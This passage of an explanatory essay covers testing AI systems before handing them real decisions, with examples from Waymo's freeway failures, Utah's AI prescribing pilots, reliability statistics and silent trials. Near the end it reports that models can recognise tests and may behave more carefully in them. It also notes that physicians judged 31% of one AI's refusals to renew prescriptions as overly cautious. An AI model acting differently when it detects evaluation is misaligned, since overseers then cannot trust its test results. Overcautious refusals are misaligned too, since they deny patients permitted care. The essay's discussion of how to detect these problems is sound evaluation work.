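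Later experiments support both parts of the argument. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people choose routes in a simulated car journey with the help of an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had been working without it. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hands-on flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental skills that matter more for delegation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

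Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in medicine. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

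The attention problem is worst when a person has to supervise. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that drivers who supervise partly automated cars get tired of watching and often trust the technology too much. A system that calls for help when needed avoids much of this, because nobody has to keep watch. But it doesn't prevent the loss of skill, and the person still has to understand each case without having followed it from the beginning. In the invented example, if these problems raise the person's failure rate on escalated cases from 20% to slightly more than 21%, the arrangement is no better than the human alone.

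An organisation could keep its staff practised by giving them some of the routine work. In the example, sending them 10% of routine cases would add about half an error per 1,000, for a total cost of 29.4, so the lead would remain. Simulator sessions, which airlines already run, are another option.

The person who receives an escalated case also needs to know the doubts about it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that a decision can go wrong even when everyone does competent work, if assumptions and uncertainties are lost before the case reaches the person who authorises the decision. The paper is theoretical, but Du and colleagues' finding that models often turn "possible" into "definite" makes the risk plausible. Hill also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI working together did not,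 on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The effects varied between tasks, and passing selected cases to a person is only one way of combining the two, so the finding supports testing an escalation system as a whole rather than rejecting escalation.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo's robotaxis are a useful test of all three positions because they carry passengers without a driver and have a long public record. By Waymo's own analysis, they had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

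This is strong evidence for the second position. It also counts against the first, because crashes that caused a serious injury or death fell by even more, 95%. Speeding, drinking and distraction cause much of the worst harm on the road, and a system can avoid all three without handling exceptions well. The human comparison group includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo also says its cars have driven too few miles to tell whether deaths alone have fallen.

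The comparison covers only surface streets, but the problems occurred on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, says that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo paused freeway driving, and all its driverless cars had new software by 29 June.

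The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo, which says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, then stopped freeway rides in its other cities.

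These failures were rare compared with the number of construction zones the cars got through. Waymo said in May that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, the 13 entries Waymo listed for 11 April to 18 May amount to about one in 29,000. The true failure rate on freeways is probably much higher, because most of the 10,000 were presumably on ordinary streets, and the filing mentions other events it does not list.

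The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three in November. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at a row of cones on the same day. The clustering supports the worry about identical copies, which an analysis that treats errors as independent, like the invented example, would miss.

Waymo's cars can contact a person for more information in unusual situations, through a feature called Remote Assistance. But a car can't request help with a construction zone it hasn't recognised. The June changes made more Remote Assistance available once a car had already made the mistake of entering a zone. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and had a collision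 after something briefly blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo has updated its software to respond better to hand signals, but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced the November recall.

California's response was closest to the second position. The department let the cars keep driving on city streets, where their record is good, and took them off freeways, where they had repeatedly failed. But it did so because of a pattern of misread situations, before anyone was hurt and without waiting for crash statistics, which is what people who hold the first position would want.

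### Evidence that would change minds

The first two positions differ on where severe harm comes from, which investigators could measure. They could take every serious injury in one field over several years, such as all severe medication errors in a group of hospitals, and have experts classify each case as routine or exceptional without knowing how it ended. If routine slips caused most of the harm, the case for requiring judgment would be much weaker in that field. The answer may well vary between driving, medicine and firefighting.

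People who rely on measured outcomes should change their minds if good records often fail to carry over when a task widens slightly. Waymo's crash rate on freeways will be informative once its cars have driven enough miles there. A rate as low as the one on city streets, despite the construction-zone entries, would support the second position. A much higher rate would show that the first 271 million miles were a poor guide to a closely related task.

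Escalation needs a more direct test. An evaluator could mix known exceptional cases into a system's ordinary work and count how many it hands over to people, and how many routine cases it hands over by mistake. The evaluator would also compare how well people handle the exceptional cases when they take over from the system with how well others handle them from the start. A staged pilot could collect the same figures. A high escalation rate would not make delegation safe if the people taking over did noticeably worse.

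Finally, organisations could track whether experts prevent more harm than they cause when they overrule an AI system. If they do, they are noticing something that the system misses, and delegating without them would lose it. If the experts instead make too many exceptions, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl said clinicians do, keeping a person in charge of every decision would make the results worse.

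## How much testing would support handing decisions to an AI system?

An organisation needs more testing when the failures it wants to rule out are rarer or more harmful. A few hundred cases without a mistake may be enough to let a system prescribe an acne cream, but not to let it decide which hospital patients can wait until morning.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from finding the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

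(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a system passes all n test cases, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower than this limit.

A pilot in Utah shows what the rule allows. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began using an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne, based on a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the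 next 400 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

The table shows, for several test sizes, what a clean record would mean and how likely the test would be to include a situation that arises once in 1,000 cases.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 situation |
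|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A limit of 0.6% may well be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm. But suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rash that looks like acne and is really a reaction to another medicine. The chance that at least one of the first 500 patients has such a rash is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, so the pilot would probably reach its third stage without including one. Even if it did include one, a single case would show little about how often the system misses them. To show that it misses fewer than 10% of these patients, the system would have to get 30 of them right in a row, and the company would need about 30,000 patients to find 30.

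Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription, so a lack of adverse events is partly due to them. Agreement is better evidence about the AI, but the target is loose. A system that disagreed with physicians in five of 100 cases would meet it, yet its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. The contract provides for outside auditors to check the results and includes a disclaimer that the state is not endorsing the technology.

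### What physicians found in an older pilot

Utah has had a second AI prescriber since January 2026. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) adds that these numbers apply to each group of medicines.

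KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that before the pilot, the company told regulators its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. In the first five months of the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. The first figure would have been a poor forecast of the second, though the difference isn't a decline, because renewing a prescription is a different task from treating an urgent case.

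Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that 97% of renewals were appropriate, counting a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one thought so. The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned. A second review of the approved renewals might have turned up objections too, so 97% is probably too high. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, gives a better comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

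After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. By the end of September, though, reviewers had flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns where both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is about 0.6% of reviewed requests if physicians had reviewed all 2,317 received by then, and more if they had reviewed fewer. These flags are consistent with the company's report of no adverse events, because an unsuitable renewal may cause no harm, or cause harm only months later.

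The most serious weakness in this evidence is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, and a larger pilot would not fix that. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests for safe use, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", they wrote, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes. If neither the AI nor the reviewer has the blood results, they can agree on thousands of renewals that those results would have ruled out.

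### How many cases make a score reliable

An evaluator who wants to choose between systems needs scores that would stay much the same with other cases. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Here r is the reliability of a single case, k is the number of cases and R is the reliability of the whole test. If r is 0.2, then 16 cases give 16 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.8. Four cases would give only 0.5, and reaching 0.9 would take 36. An r as low as 0.2 is plausible because of case specificity, the tendency to do well on one case and badly on the next. With the r of 0.37 for residents treating hormonal emergencies, a test would need about seven cases to reach a reliability of 0.8.

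These numbers are small because it takes fewer cases to rank systems than to show that one is safe. A system that passed all 16 cases could still have a failure rate of 17%.

Running one case 16 times is much cheaper than writing 16 cases, but it does not do the same job. Suppose that 20% of the variation in scores on a single run comes from lasting differences between systems, 60% from particular systems doing better on particular cases, and 20% from luck on the run. Averaging 16 runs of one case reduces only the luck, from 20 parts to 1.25:

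20 ÷ (20 + 60 + 1.25) = 0.25.

Sixteen different cases, run once each, also average out the differences between cases:

20 ÷ (20 + 80 ÷ 16) = 0.8.

Running each of those 16 cases 16 times would raise reliability only to 0.84. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but 500 error-free runs of one headache case count as one case in the rule of three.

### Choosing hard cases on purpose

Rare cases may take years to come up on their own. Evaluators can gather them faster from old records and interviews with experts, then test the system on far more of them than would come up in practice. They then have to reweight the overall score to reflect how often each kind of case actually occurs.

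Suppose 1% of a clinic's cases are exceptional, and an evaluator tests a system on 300 routine and 300 exceptional cases. It fails three of the routine cases (1%) and 45 of the exceptional ones (15%). Its failure rate on the test is 48 out of 600, or 8%. In the clinic it would be

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 15% = 1.14%.

The evaluator should report both group rates as well as the weighted average, since a failure on an exceptional case may do much more harm, as in the earlier cost example. To estimate the weights, someone has to count the exceptional cases in an unselected sample of the clinic's cases. If they make up 3% of cases instead of 1%, the expected failure rate rises to 1.42%.

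A collection of hard cases still can't include emergencies that nobody foresaw, like the DC-10's.

### Letting the AI decide in silence

A medical exam or situational judgment test that predicts how well people will perform may not do the same for AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) gives an example from Japan's medical licensing exams. GPT-4 passed them, yet language models taking such exams sometimes chose options a doctor must never choose, including euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

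A fixed test also misses some of the variation in real work. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that people differ in how they phrase requests and act on the answers. They compare current evaluation to running a clinical trial but not monitoring the drug after it goes on sale.

A silent trial collects evidence from real work before anyone depends on the system. The AI receives the same information as the staff at the same time and records a decision that nobody treating the patient can see, while the staff work as usual. Later, reviewers who don't know which decision came from the AI compare both with what happened to the patient.

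The evaluator needs more than one system to test whether scores predict results. Eight systems could take the test and then run silently on the same patients, which no hospital could arrange with eight doctors. If the systems with the best scores also made the fewest mistakes on the ward, that would be some evidence that the test predicts performance. With only eight systems, however, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The evaluator could learn more from the same data by checking whether the kinds of patients each system handled badly on the test, such as those with normal measurements, were also the kinds it handled badly on the ward.

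Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) showed why this stage is worthwhile. Their model, which used kidney scans to predict which babies had a blockage, had an AUC of 0.90 in development. In a silent trial, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Among other changes, the babies' ages and the image format were different. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

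That was a narrow image model. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) came close to running a silent trial of a language model at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool checked clinicians' decisions for errors. In the comparison group, the tool ran with its warnings hidden, so the researchers could count the problems it would have flagged. But they were studying whether the warnings helped clinicians, not whether test scores predict results. Utah's pilots are not silent trials, because the physicians see the AI's recommendation before giving their own opinion and may be inclined to accept it.

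Silent trials also have limits. If the AI marks a patient as urgent and the night doctor treats him in time, he may recover so well that the AI's decision looks like a false alarm. Reviewers have to ask whether he needed the treatment, not only whether he got worse. Because the trial is silent, the AI also can't ask the nurse questions, so it has only the information the staff chose to gather. And since nobody receives its escalations, the trial can't show how well people would handle them.

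### When old results stop applying

All these calculations assume that the system and its cases stay the same. Doctronic's physicians thought 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might be sensible, but the extra approvals would come from cases the AI used to pass to a person, so its record on easier cases would not cover them.

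A company that changes its model can sometimes avoid starting again by running the old and new versions on a stored set of cases and counting the decisions that differ. If none differ in 600 varied cases, the rule of three suggests that the new version would decide differently in fewer than 0.5% of similar cases, so most of the old record still applies. Changes to the prompt need the same check, because Wu and colleagues improved models' medical advice just by instructing them to be complete. Nolla's contract already requires all parties to sign any change to its proposal and safety protocol, and a hospital could apply the same rule to model versions and prompts.

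The stored cases must stay private, or a new version may score well because it was trained on them. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that open-ended tests without standard answers are less vulnerable to this problem, though a model could still have been trained on material about the case. Evaluators can add new cases each month and check whether a model scores much higher on the old ones.

A change of patients is harder to detect because nothing in the software changes. A system tested in a city hospital might move to a rural one where patients are older and arrive later in their illness. Reweighting the test results can correct for a different mix of familiar cases, but it can't estimate the failure rate for kinds of patient who never appeared in the test. The new hospital would need its own silent trial, though perhaps a shorter one.

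Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and newer models may well be better. Recognising a test may not change a model's decisions. To check, an evaluator can take real cases from a silent trial and present them again in the style of an exam. If the model is more careful in the exam version, its test scores overstate how well it would perform at work. The silent trial is less prone to this problem because its cases are real, provided the system has the same prompt and tools it would have at work.

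### A plan for overnight calls

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort the calls that nurses make to the night doctor. The system marks each call as urgent, uncertain or able to wait until morning. The doctor sees every patient in the first two groups, so the decision handed to the system is whether a patient can wait.

The numbers that follow are invented. The hospital gets 40 calls a night. Two are urgent, meaning the patient needs treatment before morning. A review of past records shows that night doctors wrongly leave 4% of urgent patients until morning. The hospital decides in advance that the AI must miss fewer than 2% of urgent patients. It also sets a limit on false alarms.

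| Stage | Cases | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Private test | 150 urgent cases with an easily missed cue and 150 matched cases that can wait, five runs each | No urgent patient left waiting in any run, and no more than 15% false alarms |
| Silent trial | 200 nights, with about 8,000 calls, 400 of them urgent | At most three urgent patients left waiting, and no more than 15% false alarms |
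| Doctor approves every wait | 30 nights | Doctors handle the calls they receive at least as well as before |
| AI decides, and a doctor reviews every wait within an hour | 100 nights | No serious harm from a wait, and no repeated error |
| Routine use | A 10% sample of waits each month, plus every patient who deteriorates | Same model, prompt and kind of patient |

The private test is for rare cases. If one call in every 1,000 is from a nurse about a patient who has normal measurements but "isn't right", the silent trial will include only about eight such patients. The test can include dozens, built from interviews with nurses and from past incidents. Passing all 150 of the test's urgent cases would put the system's miss rate on similar cases below 2%.

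The hospital allows a few misses in the silent trial, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Three misses among 400 urgent patients therefore give an upper limit of 7.8 ÷ 400, just under the permitted 2%. A system that truly misses 1% of urgent patients would miss four on average, so it would pass only 43% of the time. One that misses 0.5% would pass 86% of the time. The hospital has to either accept turning away some adequate systems or run a longer trial.

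Two senior doctors decide which calls were urgent. They read the full record of every patient who got treatment or deteriorated during the night, without seeing what the AI or the night doctor had decided. The false-alarm limit of 15% would allow about six non-urgent calls to the doctor each night, compared with 38 now.

The next two stages test whether the doctor understands the cases the AI passes on and whether approving a wait becomes a habit, neither of which the silent trial can test. If the AI makes the same mistake twice in one night, the hospital should stop and investigate even if neither patient is harmed, because identical errors can cluster, as Waymo's did.

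The three stages on the wards take 330 nights, and the developer will probably release a new model before they end. If the hospital records everything the AI received during the silent trial, it can run a new version on all 200 nights within days, with the outcomes already known. The recordings must stay out of the model's training data. They contain only the information collected at the time, so a version that requests a different blood test would get no result. The hospital should therefore also run the new version silently on the wards for a few weeks before switching to it.
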